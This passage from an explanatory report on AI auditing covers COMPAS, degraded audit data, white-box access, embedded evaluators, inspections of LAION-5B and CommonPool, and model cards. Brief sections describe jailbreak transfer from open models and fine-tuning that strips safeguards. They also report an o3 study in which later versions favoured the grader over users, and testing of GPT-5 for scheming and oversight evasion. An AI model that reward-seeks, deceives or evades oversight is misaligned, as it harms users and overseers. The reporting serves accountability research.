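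*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers Northpointe's reply. Northpointe said that Rudin, Wang and Coker had mistaken an informal description for a technical one, but they point out that the description was an equation. The company also said that suitable transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope, which comes close to confirming that they were right about age. It added that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its logic, but that is not the same as giving access to the people being scored. By 2020 Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent.

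Access to the formula would have let researchers settle whether it used race or a proxy for race. Individual defendants would have gained more. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score and later noticed a mistake on his form. He could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal histories and the lowest possible score, but could not tell whether someone had entered these people's data wrongly.

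Critics could find the flaws in ProPublica's work because ProPublica had published its data and code, but they could not examine Northpointe's calculations in the same way.

### When auditors get poor data

ProPublica had real scores for real people. Organisations that worry about privacy often offer less, such as totals, a smaller dataset, or artificial records that resemble the originals. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a University of Oxford study, tested how far each of these would mislead an auditor.

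The researchers used two public datasets, one covering 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and the other 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained a model on 70 percent of the records in each, to predict reoffending in the Georgia data and public health insurance coverage in the New York data. They used the other 30 percent to simulate an audit. They measured the gap between racial groups with complete data, then degraded the data in various ways and measured the gap again. They repeated the process over 100 random divisions of the records to distinguish real distortions from chance.

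For the parole model they report the difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions. For the insurance model they use the average odds difference:

average odds difference = ½ × [(difference in false-positive rates) + (difference in true-positive rates)]

In ProPublica's table, COMPAS rated 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants medium or high risk, a difference of 24 points. The average odds difference is about 21 points.

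| What the auditor gets | Effect on the measured disparity |
|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with random noise added | Close to the truth, except with small samples or extreme noise |
| A smaller sample | Right on average, but individual results vary widely |
| Records without some of the model's inputs | Large disparities shrink towards zero |
| Records with values missing for the disadvantaged group only | Too large where the groups are nearly equal, slightly too small where the disparity is large |
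| Synthetic records | Too small wherever there is a real disparity |

The noisy totals worked surprisingly well. The technique, differential privacy, adds a random amount to each count so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. A parameter called ε sets the amount of noise, and with the method used here, the average error in a count is 1/ε people. At ε = 0.5, a count is off by two people on average, which hardly matters if the true figure is 805. Zaccour and colleagues needed an ε of about 0.5 for reliable results with a sample of 1,000. With more than 5,000 people, an ε of 0.05 was enough, even though the average error rose to 20 people.

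This weakens a common reason for secrecy. Eight slightly blurred counts, four for each sex, would probably have let the journalists in Rotterdam compare the model's mistakes about women and men. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's childcare fraud algorithm using only tables of totals, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. However, an auditor who has only totals cannot look for causes or examine a group that nobody counted.

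Small samples are risky mainly when the disparity is modest. In the parole data, the model disadvantaged Black defendants, with a true gap of 7 points. More than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people, and 25 percent of samples of 500, could have led an auditor to report that it disadvantaged white defendants instead.

Missing inputs are harder to notice, because auditors often do not know which inputs the model uses. The results stay accurate if the organisation runs the full records through its model before deleting any columns, but they may not if the auditor has to run the incomplete records. For example, a model might flag everyone with three or more earlier arrests, which means 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another. If the auditor's file lacks the arrest column and the software fills in zero for everyone, the model flags nobody and the gap disappears. Disparities often come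 from facts on which the groups differ, so removing those facts makes the groups look more alike.

The experiment may exaggerate this effect. Both models showed fairly small racial disparities to begin with, so the researchers created large ones by reassigning people to racial groups according to the model's predictions. Anything that changes the predictions will then tend to shrink the gap. With the original groups, removing six weak inputs hardly changed the parole results, but removing two or three made the insurance results unreliable.

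Missing values can also make an audit report a disparity that does not exist. When the true gap was close to zero and the researchers deleted values only for the disadvantaged group, the audit overstated the gap. Removing 1 percent of the values in the five most important columns pushed more than a quarter of the estimates outside the range that complete data gave.

Synthetic data performed worst. A generator produces artificial records with statistics similar to those of the real ones. The Oxford team tried four generators. Data from one of them, PrivBayes, consistently made the groups look equal, whether or not they were. Data from the other three reflected some of the difference between fair and unfair models but understated every real disparity, including small ones the researchers had not engineered. This is probably because a generator can reproduce each column well but lose some of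 the relationships between columns, and a disparity is a relationship between group and outcome. Some auditors already work with synthetic data, and the consulting firm Deloitte presents it as a suitable tool.

In a plain-language summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) advise taking a worrying result seriously even if the data are imperfect, since poor data more often hide disparities than create false ones. That is reasonable for large disparities, but the experiment with missing values gives reason for caution about small ones. Finding no disparity in synthetic data is very weak evidence that none exists.

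### The argument for looking inside

The discussion so far has covered how a system treats groups on average. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) are more concerned with rare and hidden failures in large AI models. Besides white-box access, they ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. At the time, as far as the public knew, developers of leading models had let outside auditors do little more than send queries.

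Casper and colleagues start from the premise that queries can reveal a fault in a model but cannot rule one out. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. The paper describes several things that auditors can do with access to the model's internals.

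Access to a model's weights lets an auditor search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail. From the weights, the auditor can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would alter the output. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. One pass back through the network gives the effect of changing each of them, whereas an auditor without the weights would have to estimate those effects from a very large number of queries. Text is harder to search in this way because words cannot change by tiny amounts, but the method still works. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from attacking an open model and reusing the result.

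Auditors with access to a model's internals can also examine what information it has encoded about a user. Suppose they worry that a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Queries can only produce examples of the chatbot doing this or not doing it. With internal access, auditors can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and test whether the classifier can tell conservative from liberal users. If it can't, that is better evidence than queries can provide that the model does not treat them differently, although such methods are still imperfect, according to the paper.

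A third technique is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small number of new examples can undo most of that training. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can find out what it would do if someone removed the safeguards.

Outside-the-box access matters most for accountability. Unlike queries to the system, training records and internal test results can show that a developer knew about a fault or chose a cheaper dataset. In the COMPAS case, even exact error rates would not have revealed who at Northpointe decided to ask about jobs, or why.

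*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on queries. It treats them as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that they work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show the behaviour that users will encounter. Goyal, Cen and Ho's later comparison supports this view on unfairness between groups. The success of the noisy totals at Oxford also supports it. None of this contradicts Casper and colleagues on rare failures or causes, which averages do not capture.

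*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. The researchers trained each version to believe that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. Someone who could only query the finished model could not have made this comparison.

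### Keeping the secrets

Auditors with deeper access might leak a model that was expensive to train or that criminals could misuse. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk, some with precedents in other fields. Developers can let auditors run white-box analyses remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers. Auditors can also work in a secure room on the premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. The paper argues that these measures could reduce the risk to about the level that a company already accepts from its own employees, who may well leave for a competitor.

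Designing a remote-access service that is both flexible and safe was still an open problem when the paper appeared, because an auditor who can request enough intermediate results might be able to reconstruct the model's weights. Attackers also target auditors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an organisation with access to several companies' unreleased models will attract more attempts.

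### Terms of access in late 2026

AI companies have gradually given outsiders more access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

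METR had even deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before answering, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

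Two announcements changed these terms. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
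|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessors | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they see | Roughly what an employee sees | What falls within a scope agreed with each |
| What the company can remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| What else it can do | It cannot veto a report | It can request a delay in publication |
| What the public gets | METR's report, after redactions | Each assessor's own publications, after redactions |

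Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger, because assessors with a broad view can notice problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. But those terms apply only to METR, and Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has admitted more organisations, so if one assessor misses a problem, another is more likely to catch it. Both arrangements improve on the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

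The comparison with bank examiners makes the companies look somewhat more accountable than they are. A bank cannot choose its examiner or send it away, and the examiner's agency can impose penalties. METR and the others can publish criticism, and they may count as a forum in Bovens's terms, but someone else would have to impose any consequences. Birhane and colleagues, who treat every auditor with a contract as internal, would probably not call these external audits. In an undated post, *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR says it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

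Outside readers may see that a company has redacted something without being able to tell whether it was a trade secret or merely embarrassing. It would help if assessors stated how much the company had removed, on what grounds, and whether their conclusions would read differently if the material were restored. Casper and colleagues similarly demand that every audit disclose the auditors' access and methods.

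The subjects tested also limit how much these arrangements can help people harmed by an algorithm. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists what outsiders examined before the release of GPT-5: long periods of autonomous work; scheming, deception and evasion of oversight; laboratory planning; and offensive hacking. The list does not include unfair treatment of the kind ProPublica looked for in Broward County.

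## Inspections of open training datasets

External tests can show that a system treats people badly, but not what data it was trained on. A dataset can also harm people before anyone uses a model trained on it, for example by including their medical records or pictures of their abuse. Someone has to examine the data to learn what it contains, and what they can find depends on how much the developer discloses.

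### Five levels of disclosure

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish five levels of disclosure and ask which level each purpose requires:

| Level | What outsiders get | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Size, sources, cleaning steps, and whether the data include personal or copyrighted material | Did the developer use personal data at all? What did it do to improve quality? |
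| Supply chain | Who collected and labelled the data, with what consent, licences and pay | Did the developer license the material? Did it pay the workers fairly? |
| Membership query | A yes or no on whether the data include a given document | Did the developer use my photograph or my book? |
| Partial access | Samples, some of the component datasets, or the prompts used to generate artificial data | Do the data represent the people the system will serve, if the sample is large and random? |
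| Full access | All the data used in one or more stages of development | What rare material do the data contain, and how much of it? |

Some laws now require training-data summaries, but these only describe the data and its supply chain. A photographer can learn from a summary that a developer used copyrighted pictures, but not whether hers were among them. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that lets people query whether a training dataset includes their personal information.

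Even with full access, an auditor can't predict from the data alone how the finished system will treat people. A model trained on unbalanced data may still be fair, because developers can give extra weight to examples from an under-represented group, and a model trained on representative data may be unfair. Inspecting data is better suited to finding harm to the people who appear in it, which three inspections of image datasets all found.

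### Slurs in 80 Million Tiny Images

80 Million Tiny Images was a collection of 79 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, for training software to recognise objects. Its makers took about 76,000 labels from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and WordNet includes insults.

*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that nobody had audited the collection until Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined its labels in *Large image datasets*. They counted the images filed under several racist and misogynistic slurs and displayed samples. The collection's makers had estimated that 23 percent of the pictures, about 18 million, showed people. Prabhu and Birhane classify none of the images as consensual.

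The curators withdrew the dataset after journalists reported on the preprint. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), they explained that the dataset was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to recognise the content easily by eye. The inspection had succeeded anyway because anyone could search the text labels.

The withdrawal of Tiny Images did not extend to related datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular collections for testing image software that were derived from it. Corrections to one dataset also did not carry over to others with the same flaw. The curators of ImageNet, the best-known image dataset of the time, recommended deleting 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people, according to *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They had judged up to 1,593 categories impossible to depict, such as "bad person" and "orphan". Prabhu and Birhane found that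 at least 315 of these remained in Tencent ML-Images, another large dataset that used WordNet's categories.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Tech Policy Press that his team began investigating in about September 2023. An outsider had come to them after noticing what looked like problematic content and failing to get anyone to act. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four techniques to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM):

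- Perceptual hashing turns a picture into a fingerprint that survives small changes such as resizing. Microsoft's PhotoDNA compares such fingerprints with those of known abuse images.
- Cryptographic hashing finds exact copies of known images.
- Nearest-neighbour searches find pictures that closely resemble a given one.
- Machine-learning classifiers estimate what an unknown picture shows.

The researchers did not view the abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that they reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where possible. The researchers found 3,226 suspected images, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images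 Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

This inspection needed the whole dataset because the validated images made up about one in 5.8 million. A random sample of a million links would have had about a 16 percent chance of including at least one. The inspection also needed lists of known abuse images, which few auditors can obtain.

The images' effect on the generators' output remained uncertain. According to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers had thought that the tools made abuse imagery by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photos of children. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, the Stanford report says that the abuse images may not add much to that ability but probably have some influence. It also warns that repeated copies reinforce the images of specific victims. The inspection proved that the data contained abuse images, which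 is serious in itself, but it did not prove that they caused any particular output.

LAION took the dataset down immediately and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it obtained more than 16 million fingerprints of suspected abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, plus a further list from Thiel. It compared them with fingerprints it had already calculated for its own images, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. The three sources produced 2,861 matches, which came to 2,236 links after accounting for overlap, and LAION removed them all.

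LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says the figure refutes claims that the dataset linked to many thousands of abuse images. The upper bound is reasonable for images that the child-protection organisations already knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. But a list of fingerprints cannot match an image that nobody has reported, and only 1,714 of the 3,114 fingerprints that Thiel supplied matched anything. The number of unknown images could be higher. LAION reduced the risk from unreported images by also removing about 65 million links whose captions contained suspicious keywords and whose images its software rated as very likely to be unsafe.

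LAION also complained that it learned of the findings from the press one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. But 404 Media reports that, as early as 2021, LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that such material might be present.

### Résumés and faces in CommonPool

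DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, is a similar list of 12.8 billion images and captions. To protect privacy, its curators ran face-detection software so that the standard download program would blur the faces it found. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this had worked.

In April 2025 researchers downloaded the smallest official version of the dataset, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1 percent of the whole. They searched for suspicious entries using text recognition, keywords and a tool that detects personal information. Because the software flagged many entries wrongly, they checked the results by hand. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the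 caption.

They made two estimates for the complete dataset:

| | Résumés and cover letters of people they could find online | Images with human faces that the software missed |
|---|---|---|
| Entries searched | 12.8 million | 100,000 |
| Images picked out by software | 3,634 | 1,445 |
| Confirmed by hand | 168 | 854 |
| Estimate for all 12.8 billion | 136,000 to 200,000 | 100 million to 119 million |

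The researchers confirmed a résumé only if at least three details matched an online profile or news report about the same person. The 168 confirmed documents came from a thousandth of the dataset, so the central estimate is 168,000, and the range allows for chance in the sampling. The estimate is probably too low, because keyword searches miss some résumés and some people have no public profile. Some of the documents disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of applicants' children.

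Most of the missed faces were small, occupying fewer than 400 pixels (a 20-by-20 square), which makes the estimate for faces less serious than it sounds. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name. At that rate, the full dataset would contain nearly 7 million images with an unblurred face and a name, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 52 images.

The curators had acknowledged in the datasheet that the dataset very likely contained sensitive data. They intended it for academic research, but its licence allowed commercial use. Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, including half a million in October 2024. It is unclear whether the curators have changed the dataset since the audit.

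The audit also revealed a weakness of datasets that consist of links. By April 2025, 21.4 percent of the images in the sample would no longer download, although all had been available when the curators built the dataset. About a third of these failures came from dead links, and in 19 percent the website refused access. Someone who takes a photo offline may therefore keep it out of later downloads, but the caption stays on the list, and people who downloaded the dataset earlier may still have the photo. An auditor also sees a different dataset from the one used to train a model two years earlier.

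### Copies that outlast a withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset stops its curators from distributing it but doesn't delete existing copies. Eight months after withdrawing LAION-5B, LAION was still urging laboratories that used the old version to switch to the new one. The Stanford Internet Observatory had warned that open datasets are hard to clean or recall when no central authority hosts the images. CommonPool stayed available throughout, although its curators acknowledge that it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B.

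Models are even harder to recall than datasets. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at about the time LAION released its cleaned dataset, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. Partnership on AI (2024) reported in November that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and further trained on adult material were still the most popular means of generating child abuse imagery in dark-web communities dedicated to it.

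Inspection led LAION to take its dataset down quickly, but the takedown mainly protected people from future downloads. Inspecting the data before release would have helped the people in it far more than inspecting it afterwards.

### From an output back to its source

Someone falsely accused of a crime by a chatbot may want to know where the accusation came from. They can find out, to some extent, if the model is fully open, meaning that its developers publish the training data as well as the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, develops a family of fully open models called OLMo.

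Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that searches for passages of an OLMo reply in the model's training data. For the largest model it supports, this means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It works as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the data. To do this quickly, it uses an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so that it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.
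2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, up to 5 percent of the number of tokens in the reply.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording relates to the user's question and the whole reply.

For the second step, the tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch:

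score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

p₁ is the share of all training tokens that are identical to the first token in the stretch, and so on. Five tokens that each make up a twentieth of the data score about 3 in 10 million, while five that each make up a thousandth score 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), so the tool would select the rarer phrase. Longer stretches also score lower. In tests on 98 conversations, finding the stretches and retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds per reply.

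If the accusation appears word for word in the data, the person can often see the web page it came from and ask its publisher to correct it. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show the document caused the reply. The model may have learned the same claim from differently worded pages, which the tool would miss. If there is no match, the model may have paraphrased a source or invented the claim.

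Small changes to a text can prevent a search from finding its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a method developed for the study, on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. Each new name breaks a match into short fragments that occur in many documents.

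With open weights alone, researchers can run a model as often as they like, study its internals and train it further, but they cannot search the training data for a person's name or examine what a cleaning step removed. LAION points out that the developers of popular open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma have not released their training data. By contrast, Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, includes the programs that prepare its training data. With the data and the training code, researchers can also test directly how certain documents affect a model, by removing them, retraining a small model and comparing the results.

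### Injury by publication

Open data can also help people who want to do harm. Prabhu and Birhane used commercial image-search services to identify women in ImageNet who had been photographed without consent, for example on beaches. The women included teachers, medical professionals and professors. The researchers reported the problem to the curators but withheld the number and location of the images, because publicity might have led others to them. A list of links to abuse images can likewise help people find those images. CommonPool includes face coordinates so that faces can be blurred, but anybody can also use them to extract the faces.

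Thiel, who found the abuse images in LAION-5B, said that such a dataset should have stayed within a research operation and should not have been released openly without much more care. His investigation partly supports this view. It required the full list of links, but a vetted team could have done the same work with a private list if LAION had given it access.

Restricted access is one compromise. Researchers who want Re-LAION-5B must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. This may deter casual misuse, but agreeing to terms does not prevent people from misusing their copies. LAION also lets people who hold old copies clean them without learning which links were illegal. They compare their copy with the new release and delete any links missing from it. These include tens of millions of harmless links, which hide the few suspect ones.

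Another option is letting people search the data without downloading them. LAION-5B came with a search tool, which its makers defended as a way for people to find their own pictures and have them removed. Hong and colleagues object that the tool also helps others gather information about a person, and that few people will search a dataset they have never heard of. People who do find their own data may get little help. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

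A yes-or-no answer reveals less than a searchable archive, although even a "yes" can do harm if the dataset consists of, for example, records of patients at a clinic. A developer could reduce this risk by checking that people ask only about themselves. Search-only access would also suit companies that refuse to publish their data, since Liu and colleagues note that their tool works for any model whose provider has the full training data. But the public would have to trust the answers unless an auditor with full access checked some of them.

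Searches also work only for people who know what to look for. They would not have revealed unexpected labels like those in Tiny Images. For known abuse images, LAION's cleaning suggests a better arrangement, in which child-protection organisations send fingerprints of the images to the developer and the dataset stays with the developer. A closed company could do the same while an outside auditor observes.

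Keeping a dataset secret prevents strangers from browsing it, but models trained on it can still expose the people in it. Hong and colleagues report that researchers have got Stable Diffusion and Imagen to produce near-copies of training images. There is a strong case for restricting access to data about private individuals, but a much weaker one for letting nobody inspect it.

### Checking that nothing is missing

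Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 collections of text and publishes all but five, which are collections of pirated books. Outsiders may be able to confirm that the developer used the 95 published collections, but they would find it much harder to identify the other five because they would have to guess what to test for.

The usual test for whether a model was trained on a text relies on the tendency of models to predict text they have trained on better than similar text they have not seen. An author can try this with a book, but the result is uncertain because the model may have learned the same passages from quotations elsewhere, and models can memorise text that no one manages to extract. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models completed passages word for word although the training data contained none of their word sequences. A developer could exploit this by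 training on altered versions of a text, and an inspector who searched the data for exact phrases would find nothing.

Authors can prepare evidence by planting a unique string, known as a canary, in their work. If a model later reproduces the string, or assigns it an unusually high probability, the developer almost certainly used that work. The method helps only authors who planted a canary before the developer collected the data, and developers may filter canaries out.

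Kroll and colleagues proposed cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, for decision programs. In principle, commitments could also verify what data a model was trained on. A developer would commit to its dataset before training and then prove that every training step used only data from that set. Shen and colleagues list this as a direction for research, since existing methods need to become far more efficient for modern models. Even with such a proof, if a developer trained on text that another model had written, the committed dataset could be complete without showing what the other model had learned from.

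A disclosed dataset is good evidence that a model was trained on that data, but poor evidence that it was trained on nothing else. For now, confidence in a disclosed dataset depends mostly on the developer's word, its internal records and the chance that an employee or supplier will report a problem.

### Which datasets get inspected

LAION, a non-profit with limited resources, published its dataset and invited scrutiny. After that scrutiny led to headlines about child abuse, LAION took the dataset down and spent eight months cleaning it. Companies that never published their datasets have faced nothing comparable, although many also collected data from the web. Outsiders cannot tell whether those companies' filters are better or worse than LAION's.

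Prabhu and Birhane wrote in 2020 that many celebrated papers had used Google's JFT-300M, a dataset of more than 300 million images, though outsiders knew almost nothing about it. In Open Images, a related public dataset, they found pictures of children taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr without consent. They suspected that JFT-300M had similar problems but could not check because the dataset was closed.

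Counting scandals would make the more open developers look like the worst offenders and give developers a reason to stay closed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit may encourage secrecy, though they note that companies already disclose little. Shen and colleagues add that disclosure can expose a developer to copyright and privacy suits, so a developer may rationally risk a small penalty for disclosing too little.

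Courts can partly correct the imbalance in scrutiny between open and closed datasets. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a US district court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. But such inspections require someone with a claim and the money to pursue it, and they cover only the material in dispute. To find out whether open datasets are worse than closed ones, a regulator would have to run the same checks on both, such as matching for known abuse images.

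## What model documentation asks for and how fully it is completed

Outsiders who cannot inspect a closed dataset or model depend on what its makers write about it. The two standard forms of this documentation date from 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a list of questions for a dataset's creators to answer about its purpose, contents, collection and upkeep. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page record of who made a trained model, what it is for, and how well it works for different groups of people. Both teams borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results.

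Most of the intended readers of this documentation are developers choosing a dataset or model. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model could use its model card to "pursue remedies".

### A face dataset and a comment filter

Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs released in 2007 for testing face recognition. One of Mitchell and colleagues' example cards describes a classifier that scores online comments by how likely readers are to find them toxic. Jigsaw, a technology group owned by Google's parent company, developed the classifier.

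| What a reader may want to know | Datasheet for the face dataset | Model card for the toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it | Four named researchers, with a grant from the US National Science Foundation | Jigsaw |
| When | Released in October 2007 | 2017, with no separate date for the later version that the card also covers |
| How | Software collected news photos and detected faces; an operator removed errors and took names from captions | A neural network learned from comments on sites such as Wikipedia, labelled by crowd workers; the data are proprietary |
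| Intended use | Testing whether two photos show the same person | Helping human moderators and giving feedback to commenters |
| Uses to avoid | High-stakes tasks such as law enforcement | Fully automated moderation; judging specific individuals |
| Groups of people | 77.5% of subjects male, 83.5% white | Results for comments that mention sexual orientation, gender identity or race |
| Consent | "No" | No such field |
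| Contact | A researcher's email address | None, though the template has a field for it |

The version field matters because a model's performance can change between versions. The classifier's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. If a website used the first version to block a harmless comment in 2017, the commenter would need that version's results, which a card covering only the latest version would leave out.

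The list of uses to avoid may be the most valuable part for a court. A website that let the classifier delete comments with no human check would be ignoring the developer's advice, and the card would help to prove it. The list can also protect the developer, who can rule out every risky use in advance and then blame the customer.

Neither document covers the decision to use the system on a particular person. The toxicity card also omits the cut-off score, because each website chooses its own. It instead reports how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments across all possible cut-offs. A blocked commenter could learn from the card that the classifier is worse at judging comments about gay people, but not how many harmless comments the website had blocked.

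The datasheet has gaps of a different kind. Its answers on ethical review, on notifying the people in the photos and on any analysis of the dataset's impact on them are all "Unknown". Gebru and colleagues compiled the answers from published sources more than ten years after the dataset's release. They chose this dataset largely because its creators had documented it unusually well, but nobody could recover what the creators had not recorded. Gebru and colleagues therefore advise dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data.

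Lawyers and product teams also influenced the questions. When Gebru and colleagues tried a draft at two large American technology companies, teams tended to avoid the questions in the separate section on law and ethics, so the researchers spread them through the rest of the form. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones, such as whether people consented. The factual answers are probably more useful to a court, since a developer's opinion of its own compliance is weak evidence. But Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk, which gives the organisation a reason to write less.

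### System cards from large developers

The largest AI companies publish longer documents, often called system cards, that cover a model together with its safeguards. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documentation of five models from 2025:

| Developer and model | What the documentation emphasises |
|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, sustainability and safety tests |
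| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attacks and knowledge that could serve harmful ends |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, safeguards and further training |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Attacks staged by several outside organisations, biological and cyber risks, deception and flattery |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 | Risks from autonomous action, studies of the model's internals, cheating on tasks and the model's own welfare |

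This brief comparison records which topics the companies cover, but not in how much depth. It does show that the companies don't follow a common outline, so readers can't easily compare the models' results. Most of the topics concern misuse, autonomy and the model's general behaviour. Someone whose job application was rejected by a product built on one of these models would find much less about their own problem.

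### What the surveys counted

The largest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in 2022 and found model cards for 32,111 of them, or 42.8 percent. (The paper's text gives 44.2 percent, but its own figures support the lower number.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads, so most undocumented models were little used.

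The researchers then searched the cards for keywords that indicate particular sections:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they trained a model and seldom how well it worked. By these figures, about 7 percent of all models on the site had a card with an evaluation section. Those sections tended to give one overall result, which can hide a high error rate for a particular group. Among the 100 most popular models, 89 percent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production use.

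The keyword search used only a handful of terms, so it may have missed some sections. Mamirov and colleagues later found 947 different section names in 100 cards, including 97 for information about how to use a model. This inconsistency also makes cards harder to compare, because a regulator looking at a thousand of them would first have to work out which sections correspond.

Mamirov and colleagues checked each of their 100 cards for 11 topics and rated each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test results and the computing power it needs. About 65 percent covered safety tests, and about 60 percent covered bias and uses to avoid, often superficially. These figures are much higher than those of Liang and colleagues, but the two teams chose and read their cards differently, so the figures do not prove that documentation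 improved.

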